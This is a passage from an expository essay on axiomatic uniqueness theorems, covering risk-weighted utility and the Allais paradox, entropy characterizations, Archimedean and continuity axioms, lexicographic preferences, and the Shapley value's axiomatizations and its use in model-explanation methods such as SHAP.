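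where x₁ is the worst outcome and the sum covers all the others in ascending order. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², benefits that arrive only in the best cases count for less. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, gambles 1 and 2 are then worth 1 and 0.990, while gambles 3 and 4 are worth 0.012 and 0.020. These are the Allais preferences. Expected utility with the same numbers would favor gamble 2, by 1.09 to 1.

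Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem, which fixes the probabilities and r uniquely and the utilities up to a choice of unit and zero point. One of its axioms restricts the requirement behind vNM independence to gambles that rank the tickets in the same order. Ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12–100 in gamble 2 but more in gamble 3, so the restricted axiom does not apply to the Allais choices.

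Supporters of risk-weighted utility argue that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. One person takes a sure cup of coffee over a coin toss for two cups or none because a second cup would be unpleasant. Another makes the same choice because, although they would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, they care more about having at least one. Expected utility theory must represent both people as getting less from the second cup than from the first.

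The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. The first refusal means that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 9% with each additional $210 of wealth, so even an enormous gain is worth little. Risk weighting avoids this implausible conclusion. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(½) = 0.47 refuses the small bet but accepts the large one if the possible gain is above about $1,130.

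Defenders of expected utility can instead redescribe the outcomes. If ticket 1 in gamble 2 pays "nothing, and regret at having turned down a sure million", the contradiction disappears, because the outcome is no longer the same as in gamble 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two worries about this strategy. If outcomes can be redescribed freely enough, any choices would satisfy the axioms. The completeness axiom would also require preferences about impossible lotteries, such as one that offers a 10% chance of "a million dollars with the comfort of certainty".

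The case for vNM independence is that the choice within each pair makes no difference if one of tickets 12–100 comes up. This is persuasive for someone who cares only about what each ticket pays, but it does not show that a person must be indifferent to features of the gamble as a whole, such as a guaranteed minimum. Critics of rank-dependent theories have other arguments, chiefly that these theories lead to inconsistent plans over time.

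### When tossing a coin changes the outcome

In the candidate class, a lottery is defined only by its final probabilities. A coin toss that gives B on both heads and tails is therefore the same lottery as B itself, so an agent's preferences cannot reflect enjoyment or dislike of the toss itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that their framework could not express a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction.

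Royden and colleagues tried to measure a utility of gambling in sailors and students by finding the sure amount that each person considered as good as a gamble, then subtracting the gamble's average payoff. But they pointed out that the two amounts can also differ for someone who maximizes expected utility and doesn't value each extra dollar equally. A model based on this explanation predicted the sailors' choices better than the gambling model did.

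Rommeswinkel (2019), in *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, changes the candidate class instead. A mixture of a lottery with itself no longer has to equal that lottery, though the order in which an agent resolves a multi-stage lottery still makes no difference. With completeness, transitivity, continuity and vNM independence all in place, the value of getting a with probability μ and b otherwise must be

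U = μ^r U(a) + (1 − μ)^r U(b) + q H_r(μ)

for some positive number r and some number q of either sign. If r = 1, H₁ is the Shannon entropy of the two probabilities, so the agent maximizes expected utility plus or minus a multiple of entropy. For any other r, the formula distorts the probabilities, and H_r(μ) = 1 − μ^r − (1 − μ)^r. Rommeswinkel calls this Rényi entropy, but it has the form of Tsallis entropy, up to a constant factor.

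Entropy appears because the agent can resolve a three-way lottery in different orders, and the total gain or loss from the process must be the same in each. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first stage can separate either the first or the last outcome from the other two. Shannon entropy meets this condition. Separating the last outcome first gives 0.650 + ⅚ × 0.971 = 1.459 bits, the same total as in Shannon's own example, which starts by separating the first outcome. The proof ends with an equation that expresses this condition, and its solutions are the same two kinds of entropy that the chain rule allows with weights p and p^q.

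When r is not 1, subtracting q from every utility removes the entropy term, so that term only reflects where the zero point is. The Shannon term, which appears when r is 1, can't be removed by changing the zero point.

Rommeswinkel shows that a dislike of entropy can explain the Allais choices without distorted probabilities. The four gambles have entropies of 0, 0.380, 0.347 and 0.325 nats. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 again, and a penalty of half the entropy, gambles 1 and 2 are worth 1 and 0.90, and gambles 3 and 4 are worth −0.06 and 0.04. These choices do not violate vNM independence in the new setting, because a sure million is no longer a mixture of an 11% chance and an 89% chance of a million.

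The explanation also implies that the same agent prefers a sure $1 million (worth 1) to a lottery that pays $1 million with probability 99% and $5 million otherwise (worth 0.982), although the lottery can never pay less. Any penalty proportional to Shannon entropy has this effect when the chance of the better prize is small enough. This preference makes sense if the agent dislikes the act of gambling, but it is odd as a general attitude to risk. The assumption that only final probabilities matter comes from the definition of a lottery, not from the four axioms.

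### What the theorem says about a mind

An agent that satisfies the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this does not make the agent an expected utility maximizer, just as describing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it human. In their example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

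Other descriptions fit the same preferences. The utilities in the theorem are unique only among those that an agent combines by taking a weighted arithmetic mean. If we replace each utility u by e^u, then A, B and C have values of 2.72, 2.01 and 1, and an agent who maximizes the weighted geometric mean of these values makes the same choices as one who maximizes expected utility.

An agent's beliefs can also be described in more than one way. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. But if a probability p fits those preferences, so does the number 1/(1 − p) − 2, provided the decision rule changes to match. On this scale, probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8, which do not obey the laws of probability.

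The philosopher Lyle Zynda concluded in 2000 that only the features shared by all such descriptions are real. On his view, an agent can consider rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely the agent considers it. Meacham and Weisberg object that the sizes of these differences explain behavior. Someone offered a prize for picking a true statement would immediately choose "2 + 2 = 4" over "George W. Bush is an alien", but might hesitate between "George W. Bush is an alien" and "Dick Cheney is an alien".

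One can reply to Zynda that the simplest description has a special standing. Physicists could measure length on a distorted scale and complicate every law to compensate, but they would have no reason to. Likewise, probabilities and ordinary averages give the simplest account of the agent's choices. Unlike Zynda's view, this reply also keeps the differences in degree that Meacham and Weisberg want.

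But the simplest account of someone's choices need not be the simplest account of everything known about them, and the simplest account of Holmes's choices is false. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that beliefs affect fear and anger as well as choices, and that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Simplicity therefore supports expected utility as a hypothesis about how a mind works, and other evidence can overturn that hypothesis.

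A similar gap affects the claim that people ought to maximize expected utility. If everyone ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows only that everyone ought to have preferences that some expected utility maximizer could have. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, whose beliefs and desires favor drinking a glass of fine whisky but who pours it down the sink. Jones breaks none of the axioms if Jones's choices match those of some puritanical maximizer. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, avoids the gap by working in the opposite direction. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives what an agent should prefer from dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world.

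## Continuity and Archimedean axioms

Philosophers and economists dispute vNM independence far more than continuity, which they often present as a technical condition. Most of the theorems discussed so far include such a condition. Some of these exclude only formulas that nobody could use, but others exclude views that people hold.

### Prime factors and the logarithm

In Shannon's proof, the entropy L(n) of n equally likely outcomes satisfies L(mn) = L(m) + L(n), but so does the number of prime factors of n, counted with repetition. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors, 11 has one, and their product, 88, has four. Leinster points out that we can choose any value for each prime, and the equation then fixes the values for all other positive integers.

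Adding a condition on growth leaves only multiples of the logarithm. Paul Erdős proved that it is enough for L never to decrease. The prime-factor count fails this condition because 8 scores higher than 11. It is also enough for the difference between L(n) and L(n + 1) to shrink to zero as n grows. The prime-factor count fails this condition too. For example, 65,536 is 2¹⁶ and scores 16, while 65,537 is prime and scores 1.

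Shannon's monotonicity axiom supplies the first growth condition. Faddeev's theorem has no such axiom, but we can get the second condition from continuity. Separating one of n + 1 equally likely outcomes from the rest gives, by the chain rule,

L(n + 1) = H(n/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)) + (n/(n + 1)) L(n)

When n is large, one outcome of the first stage is almost certain. By continuity, the entropy of that stage is therefore close to the entropy of a certain outcome, which is zero by the chain rule. Leinster shows that the difference between L(n) and L(n + 1) must then also shrink to zero.

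Without a growth condition, the chain rule allows strange measures. Suppose all probabilities are fractions, and define the surprisal of a fraction as the number of prime factors in its denominator minus the number in its numerator. The average surprisal then satisfies the chain rule. In Shannon's example, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, this gives 1.167 = 1 + ½ × 0.333. But a fair coin has an entropy of 1, while a coin with probabilities of 50/101 and 51/101 has an entropy of −1.50. The theorem fails without the growth condition, but the condition is easy to defend because nobody would accept this as a measure of uncertainty.

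### Cauchy's equation

Extending such a measure from fractions to all probabilities leads to an equation that Augustin-Louis Cauchy studied in 1821:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

The obvious solutions are f(x) = cx. The equation implies that f(2x) = 2f(x), that f(x/3) = f(x)/3, and so on, so f(q) = cq for every fraction q, where c = f(1). But √2 is not a fraction, and the equation does not connect f(√2) with f(1). We could set f(1) = 1 and f(√2) = 0, which gives f(a + b√2) = a for all fractions a and b.

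To cover every real number, we would have to make similar choices for √3, π and uncountably many others. No rule is known for making them all, but the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that some complete set of choices exists. Georg Hamel used it in 1905 to prove that irregular solutions exist. These solutions are so erratic that the graph of each one comes arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. In the example, the function's value at 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005, is 99.

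Even weak regularity conditions remove all of these solutions:

- Continuity at one point is enough. By the equation, f(x + t) − f(x) equals f(t) whatever x is, so if small steps have small effects at one point, they have small effects everywhere. A continuous function that equals cx at every fraction equals cx at every number.
- Monotonicity is enough. If f is increasing, f(√2) lies between f(1.4142) and f(1.4143), and further decimals narrow the range to a single value.
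- Measurability is enough. A function is measurable if, for any given value, the set of inputs where the function is below that value has a well-defined length, even if the set is scattered.

Leinster gives Stefan Banach's proof of the last result. A measurable function f is continuous on some set V that fills more than two thirds of the interval from 0 to 1. If we shift V by a distance x of less than one third, V and its copy both fit in an interval of length 4/3, but their combined length is more than 4/3, so they overlap. This means there is a y such that y and x + y are both in V. Since f(x) = f(x + y) − f(y), and f is continuous on V, f(x) must be small when x is small. So f is continuous at 0, which is enough to prove the result.

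According to Leinster, every function for which anyone has written, or ever will write, an explicit formula is measurable. Robert Solovay proved in 1970 that, without the axiom of choice, it is consistent to assume that all functions are measurable. Under that assumption, Cauchy's equation has no irregular solutions.

In 1964 P. M. Lee improved Faddeev's theorem by replacing continuity with measurability. *Some functional equations related to the characterizations of information measures* (2013) also lists similar improvements by Helge Tverberg, who assumed integrability, and Daróczy, who assumed only that the entropy of two outcomes is continuous where one outcome has probability zero.

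Leinster notes that, given the axiom of choice, every theorem of this type needs some regularity condition. If f is an irregular solution to Cauchy's equation, then −Σ pᵢ f(log pᵢ) satisfies the chain rule but is not a multiple of Shannon entropy. A condition like Lee's is therefore necessary, but Lee's excludes only measures that nobody could write down. It works only if the candidate measures are defined for all real probabilities. If probabilities had to be rational, every measure would be measurable, including the one based on prime factors.

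### Lives before money

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected number of lives saved and uses expected money only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy vNM independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in expected lives and money by the same factor, so it cannot change which of the two is preferred.

Lexical preferences violate continuity. An agent who ranks saving lives lexically above money prefers saving a life to receiving $1 million, and prefers $1 million to nothing. Continuity then requires some chance of saving a life, with nothing otherwise, to be exactly as good as the $1 million. But the agent prefers any chance above zero to the money, however small, and prefers the money to a chance of zero.

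Conditions that rule out such infinite differences in importance are called Archimedean axioms. Luce and Narens, in *Intrinsic Archimedeanness and the Continuum*, trace them to ancient mathematicians, who used them to exclude infinitely large and small quantities. If preferences satisfy the other three vNM axioms, continuity is equivalent to an Archimedean axiom.

Single numbers cannot represent the lives-first agent's preferences, even if the numbers need not be averages. For each probability of saving a life, the agent prefers that chance plus $1 million to the chance alone, so the two options need different numbers, with an interval between them. The intervals for different probabilities cannot overlap, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of saving a life, regardless of the money. The preferences would therefore require uncountably many separate intervals, which is impossible,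 as in the proof that Aczél's theorem does not need continuity.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved, without assuming continuity, that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and vNM independence, each outcome has a list of utilities rather than a single number. The agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes and compares lotteries by the first entry in which they differ, as a dictionary orders words. This is called lexicographic utility. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, explains that the list is finite if there are finitely many outcomes but can be infinitely long otherwise. Nakamura also gives a series of successively weaker Archimedean axioms, starting with the ordinary one, in which the nth axiom limits the list to n entries. The agent therefore averages utilities even without continuity, which only reduces the list to one entry.

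The entries are less unique than ordinary utilities. One can choose a unit and zero point for each entry, as with an ordinary utility, but one can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). For example, replacing "money" with "money plus $5 million per life saved" changes none of the agent's preferences, because the second entry matters only when expected lives saved are equal.

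*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic preferences in 1947. In work on AI safety, Shakerinava and colleagues study a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a catastrophic outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If preferences among safe lotteries satisfy the usual axioms, an agent then needs two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else. Other researchers have proposed similar priorities for self-driving vehicles.

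### Whether rationality requires continuity

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. Almost everyone who crosses a road to buy a candy bar accepts such a chance, even though refusing it sounds prudent.

That shows only that most people don't have such preferences. To show that they are irrational, Gustafsson looks for a money pump, a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. He argues that money pumps work against violations of the other three axioms, but he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

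The lives-first agent would pay $1 million for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life, and just as much for a chance a trillion times smaller. The seller is almost certain to keep the money and provide nothing. Likewise, an agent that puts safety first would pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk. Gustafsson considers it irrational to be this close to pure exploitation, though he concedes that this principle may be less secure than the one against paying for nothing.

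The obvious reply is that the agent gets a chance that it values more than the money. Gustafsson calls such behavior fanatical but acknowledges that infinite differences in preference may justify it. His argument is therefore compelling only if rationality already forbids infinite differences, which is the point in dispute. He also describes a rule that violates continuity but can never lead to a sure loss. It minimizes the chance of the worst outcome, then of the second worst, and so on.

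A more practical objection is that real options almost never tie exactly. If two jobs differ by one in a trillion in their expected effect on lives, the lives-first agent ignores their salaries, so money would hardly ever affect its choices. Some planning methods avoid this by treating small differences in the first priority as ties. But if an agent does this for every pair of options, its preferences can become intransitive. Suppose it ignores differences in risk below one in a million and compares ten jobs, each half a millionth riskier than the previous one but slightly better paid. It prefers each job to the previous one, but prefers the first to the tenth.

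These are good reasons for most people to reject strict priorities, but they do not show that someone who accepts the consequences is inconsistent. The continuity axiom is better understood as a claim about values, namely that nothing is infinitely more important than anything else.

### Why choices cannot refute the axiom

Three choices can refute transitivity, and the two Allais choices can refute vNM independence if we take the outcomes as described. But no finite set of choices can refute an Archimedean axiom taken by itself.

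Suppose the lives-first agent faces a finite list of choices, each between two options. Whenever the two options differ in expected lives, they differ by at least a trillionth of a life, and they never differ by more than $1 million in expected money. An ordinary expected utility maximizer who values each life at more than 10¹⁸ dollars would make all the same choices. A longer list might require a higher value, but for any finite list there is a finite value that works.

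A single choice can refute the hypothesis that a person gives one good strict priority over another. For example, someone who takes $1 million instead of a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life does not give lives strict priority over money. But observations cannot establish a strict priority. They also cannot establish the Archimedean axiom in general, because it covers infinitely many comparisons.

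Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, traces the problem to the form of these axioms. For lengths, the axiom is that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will be at least as long as any given longer rod. Because there is no limit on how many copies this may take, the axiom is in effect an infinite list of alternatives (one copy is enough, or two are, or three are, and so on). Ordinary first-order logic allows only finite sentences, so it cannot express the axiom.

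Narens uses the compactness theorem of logic to prove that such an axiom does not follow from the others. By this theorem, a set of first-order sentences can all be true together if the sentences in every finite subset can. We can add to the other axioms of measurement the sentences "one copy is not enough", "two copies are not enough", and so on without end. Any finite subset of the resulting set is true of ordinary lengths if the short rod is short enough. So there must be a system that satisfies all the other axioms but where no finite number of copies is enough.

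We can still measure things in such systems with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive fraction. If the lives-first agent assigns a utility of 1 to saving a life, the utility of $1 million is infinitesimal. Mundy (1987), in *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, also derives the basic properties of physical scales without an Archimedean axiom. Ordinary numbers are convenient, which is a reason to use the axiom but not evidence that it is true of someone's values.

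### A test for technical axioms

We can judge a supposedly technical axiom by dropping it and seeing what new solutions appear. If they are unusable, little depends on the axiom, but if they include a position that someone holds, the axiom needs its own defense.

| Axiom | What appears without it | Does anyone use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity, in Aczél's theorem on averages | nothing new | not applicable |
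| Measurability, in Lee's theorem | measures that nobody can write down | no |
| Growth condition, for L(mn) = L(m) + L(n) | counts of prime factors | not to measure uncertainty |
| Continuity, for additive and subadditive entropies | mixtures with Hartley entropy | yes, to measure storage |
| Strict increase, in Cox's theorem | three grades of plausibility | yes, to reason about what is possible |
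| Continuity, in the vNM theorem | strict priorities | yes, to put safety first |

The test misses some drawbacks. The density condition in Cox's theorem, for example, excludes problems involving only a pair of dice, as well as contrived cases. The result can also change over time, since other people found uses for Rényi's entropies only after he derived them.

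## The Shapley value and its many axiom systems

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work, now called the Shapley value. Other researchers have since derived the same rule from many different lists of axioms. *Axiomatizations of the Shapley value in cooperative games with transferable utility* (Li and Xu, 2024) reviews these under seven headings. The variety makes the Shapley value a good case for asking whether several uniqueness theorems support a formula better than one does.

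A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every coalition, meaning the amount its members can produce without the others. The empty coalition is worth 0, and players can transfer money freely. The candidate class contains every rule that turns v into one payoff for each player. It excludes rules that use other information, such as how much each player needs the money, and rules that return a range of acceptable divisions.

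### Dividing the value of a pair of gloves

Suppose Ann has a left glove, and Bob and Carol each have a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing. A coalition is therefore worth 1 if it contains Ann and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which joining raises its worth. The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution when the players arrive one at a time in a random order:

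φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S without player i, and the weight is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Ann completes a pair unless she arrives first, so she gets 2/3. Bob completes one only in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, so he gets 1/6. Carol also gets 1/6, by symmetry.

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition S the same weight. Ann's glove adds 1 to three of the four coalitions she could join, and Bob's adds 1 only when he joins Ann alone. The Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4, more than there is to share.

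### Shapley's axioms

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state Shapley's theorem with four axioms:

1. Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the coalition of all players.
2. Symmetry: two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
3. Null player: a player who never contributes anything gets nothing.
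4. Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in the two games.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because Shapley's original list combined efficiency and the null player axiom into one. The number of axioms is therefore a poor measure of how strong they are together.

The proof uses unanimity games, in which a coalition has a worth of 1 if it contains every member of some group R, and 0 otherwise. Players outside R are null players and get nothing. The members of R are interchangeable and must share 1, so each gets 1/|R|. As Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, explain, every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way, so the payoffs in these games determine all the others. For the gloves,

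v = u(Ann, Bob) + u(Ann, Carol) − u(Ann, Bob, Carol)

Ann gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and Bob gets 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The theorem needs no regularity axiom. Additivity is a form of Cauchy's equation, which has irregular solutions, but efficiency excludes them. If we multiply a unanimity game by any real number c, the members of R must share a total of c, so their payoffs cannot vary irregularly with c.

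Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend, and Basteck and Huettner find it less normatively appealing than the other three. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, interprets it in terms of averages. If a coin toss will decide which of two games is played, each player's value should be the average of that player's values in the two games. This is reasonable if the Shapley value measures what a player can expect from a game before it starts, but it is a weaker argument for how to divide money fairly after the players have earned it.

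### Changing one axiom

Each of the four axioms excludes other rules, and most of these have defenders.

| Change to Shapley's list | A rule that results | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Replace efficiency with neutrality toward mergers | Banzhaf value | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Drop symmetry | contributions in the fixed order Ann, Bob, Carol | 0, 1, 0 |
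| Give null players half an equal share | midpoint of Shapley value and equal division | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Give null players an equal share | equal division | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Drop additivity | nucleolus | 1, 0, 0 |

Without efficiency, and with mild extra conditions, the values that satisfy the remaining axioms are the semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions where the weight depends only on the size of the coalition. Gevaert and Saeys report that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue under which two players who merge into one get the same total as they did separately. Under the Shapley value, Bob and Carol get 1/3 between them if they act separately, but 1/2 if they merge before negotiating with Ann.

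Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, considers giving null players a fraction ε of an equal share. The only rule that satisfies this and the other three axioms gives each player 1 − ε times their Shapley value plus ε times an equal share. One reason to want such a rule is that a member of a society who cannot contribute may still deserve something. Without any axiom about null players, the other three don't determine how much of the proceeds of the unanimity game on a coalition R goes to players outside R. This leaves n − 1 numbers to choose, one for each size of R below n.

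If there is a division that no coalition could improve on by breaking away, the nucleolus chooses one. For the gloves, the only such division gives everything to Ann. If Bob received anything, Ann and Carol could leave and split his share. The Shapley value gives Ann and Bob a total of 5/6, although they could earn 1 without Carol. This is a serious objection to using the Shapley value to predict what traders will agree to, but not to using it to measure contribution.

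### Derivations without additivity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payoff is too. From this axiom, the proof needs only marginality, the consequence that a player's payoff depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

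The glove example shows how marginality replaces additivity. The term u(Ann, Carol) has no effect on Bob's contributions, so removing it leaves his payoff unchanged. The remaining game is u(Ann, Bob) − u(Ann, Bob, Carol). Removing u(Ann, Bob) from this smaller game has no effect on Carol's contributions, and it leaves three interchangeable players sharing −1, so Carol gets −1/3. The payoffs in the smaller game add up to 0, so Ann and Bob together get 1/3. They are interchangeable there, so each gets 1/6, which is also Bob's payoff in the original game. By the same reasoning, Carol gets 1/6 in the original game, and Ann gets the remaining 2/3.

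In 1980, the economist Roger Myerson instead compared games with different sets of players. Under the balanced contributions axiom, any two players would each lose the same amount if the other left. Together with efficiency, this determines every payoff. If Bob left, Ann and Carol would split the 1 equally, since either would get nothing without the other. Ann would therefore lose a − 1/2, where a is her payoff in the full game. If Ann left, Bob would lose his whole payoff, which must therefore equal a − 1/2. The same is true of Carol. The three payoffs add up to 1, so a = 2/3.

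Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, assigned each game a number P, called the potential. A player's payoff is the amount by which P would fall if that player left, and the only requirement is that these payoffs be efficient. A single glove has a potential of 0, as do Bob and Carol together. For Ann and Bob alone, efficiency requires 2P = 1, so P = 1/2, and the same holds for Ann and Carol. With all three players, efficiency requires 3P − 1/2 − 1/2 − 0 = 1, so P = 2/3. Ann's payoff is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, and Bob's is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

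Hart calls it remarkable that one requirement is enough. But a second assumption is built into the setup, namely that payoffs are differences in a single number. If Bob leaves, Ann's payoff falls by

P(all) − P(without Ann) − P(without Bob) + P(without both)

This expression stays the same if we exchange Ann and Bob, so having a potential implies balanced contributions. The converse also holds, because balanced contributions ensure that we get the same P whichever order we add the players in.

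The potential has the practical advantage of using only the game in question and its subgames, the games among some of its players. Someone dividing the proceeds of one business might reasonably ask why it matters how a rule treats every other imaginable business. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that Shapley's own axioms also avoid this objection, since we need to apply them only to the games we can make by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game.

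Basteck and Huettner keep efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and replace additivity with two conditions against manipulation. The first is that a coalition cannot increase its members' total payoff by lowering its own worth. The second, reallocation-proofness, is that a coalition cannot increase that total by shifting credit among its members in a way that leaves its worth and every outsider's marginal contributions unchanged. With any number of players except two, only the Shapley value satisfies all five axioms.

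In their example, a company divides the credit for sales among search, display and email advertising. The managers of search and email credit email alone with 12 sales that also depend on search. They gain nothing if this leaves display's contributions unchanged. But if they make display seem to add 12 fewer sales to email, the Shapley value credits them with 2 more sales between them. A stronger axiom would prevent this too, but equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it. The weaker axiom is sensible because outsiders are more likely to notice a manipulation that affects them, but someone worried about manipulation in general has a reason to prefer equal division.

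### Whether the systems corroborate one another

For a fixed set of players, Shapley's list and Young's are logically equivalent, because each is equivalent to the same formula. Anyone who knows both theorems should therefore be equally confident in both lists. A second list can increase that confidence only by supplying new reasons. Someone with no opinion about additivity, for example, might be sure that a pay scheme should never penalize a worker for becoming more productive in every team. Young's theorem gives this person a reason to accept the Shapley value, which Shapley's theorem did not.

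Likewise, a person who thinks Bob and Carol should not profit from merging has a reason to reject the formula, and therefore at least one axiom in every list.

How many separate reasons do the lists contain?

| List | Efficiency | Symmetry | Other assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | yes | yes | null player, additivity |
| Young | yes | yes | strong monotonicity |
| Basteck and Huettner | yes | yes | null player, two conditions against manipulation |
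| Myerson | yes | not assumed | balanced contributions |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | yes | not assumed | payoffs are differences in a potential |

The table contains fewer distinct axiom systems than it suggests. Young points out that marginality is already implicit in Shapley's axioms. If a player's contributions are the same in two games, the player is a null player in the difference between them, so additivity makes the two payoffs equal. Basteck and Huettner prove that, for efficient rules, reallocation-proofness is equivalent to a weaker form of marginality, which applies only when the total to be shared also stays the same. The first three lists therefore all express the idea that a player's payoff should depend on that player's own contributions. The last two both rely on balance between pairs of players.

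Changing the axiom that all the lists share shows that these two ideas are different. Suppose players may split into separate groups when that is more productive, and the amount to be shared is the most that any such grouping can produce. Exactly one rule still satisfies balanced contributions, but no rule is additive. If two people produce 1 each when apart and nothing together, they have 2 to share. In a second game they lose 1 each when apart and nothing together, so they have 0 to share. In the sum of the two games, every coalition is worth 0, so there is nothing to share, but additivity requires the payoffs to total 2. With three or more players, no rule satisfies strong monotonicity either. Myerson's theorem therefore adds real support to Shapley's, but the potential adds little to Myerson's.

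None of this supports efficiency itself, because every list assumes it. Efficiency is hardly in doubt when people divide a sum of money, because the problem is to divide the whole sum. It has no such justification when the aim is to measure voting power. Suppose a motion passes if Ann and at least one of Bob and Carol vote for it, and each person is equally likely to vote either way. Ann's vote then decides the outcome with probability 3/4, and Bob's and Carol's with probability 1/4 each. These are the Banzhaf values, and there is no reason they should add up to 1.

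### From players to features of a model

Machine learning researchers use the Shapley value to explain predictions. The players are the features of an input, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Each feature's payoff, called its attribution, is its share of the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and defended with a uniqueness theorem.

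But a game must assign a worth to every coalition, and most models cannot make a prediction from only some of their inputs, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several definitions of absence and concludes that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

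One common choice is to define the worth of a set of features as the average prediction over the cases that match the explained case on those features. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a model has two features, x and y, and its output is y². Almost all the data consist of two equally common cases, x = 1, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 2, so the average output is 2.5. There is also one very rare case, x = 5, y = 5, with an output of 25. Explaining this output means dividing the difference of 22.5 between the features. Either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the rare case, so either feature alone raises the average from 2.5 to 25. The features are therefore interchangeable in this game, and the Shapley value gives each of them 11.25, although the model doesn't use x.

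All of Shapley's axioms hold for the game, so the theorem has not failed, but they don't hold for the model. Attributing 11.25 to x is defensible as a measure of how much x reveals about the prediction, but badly misleading as evidence that the model uses x. Whether the model uses x might be the question when x is a person's sex and the law forbids using it.

The same problem occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the features, but this method gave those seven nonzero attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions for a patient identical, because any single feature value would then identify the patient.

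Their repair, Baseline Shapley, replaces absent features with values from a chosen reference input, the baseline. In the example, a baseline of x = 1, y = 1 gives x an attribution of 0 and y an attribution of 24. The uniqueness theorem for this method applies its axioms to the model itself. Besides linearity, symmetry and zero attributions for unused features, it requires that attributions not depend on a feature's units or zero point. It also requires that raising a feature never lower its attribution if the model's output never falls when that feature rises. The theorem as stated for models omits efficiency but needs it, because a method that gives every feature 0 would satisfy the other axioms.

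Even with efficiency, replacing the last of these axioms with a proportionality axiom leads to a different method, integrated gradients, which adds up each feature's effect along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a model that cubes the sum of its two features, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. The baseline is also a free choice. In the earlier example, a baseline of x = 1, y = 2 reduces y's attribution from 24 to 21. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For instance, a baseline that matches a rejected loan applicant's age restricts the explanation to things the applicant can change.

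Gevaert and Saeys describe such methods as combinations of three choices: which model behavior to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results. Shapley's theorem settles only how to combine the results, and they list fifteen methods that all use his weights for this but differ in the other two choices.

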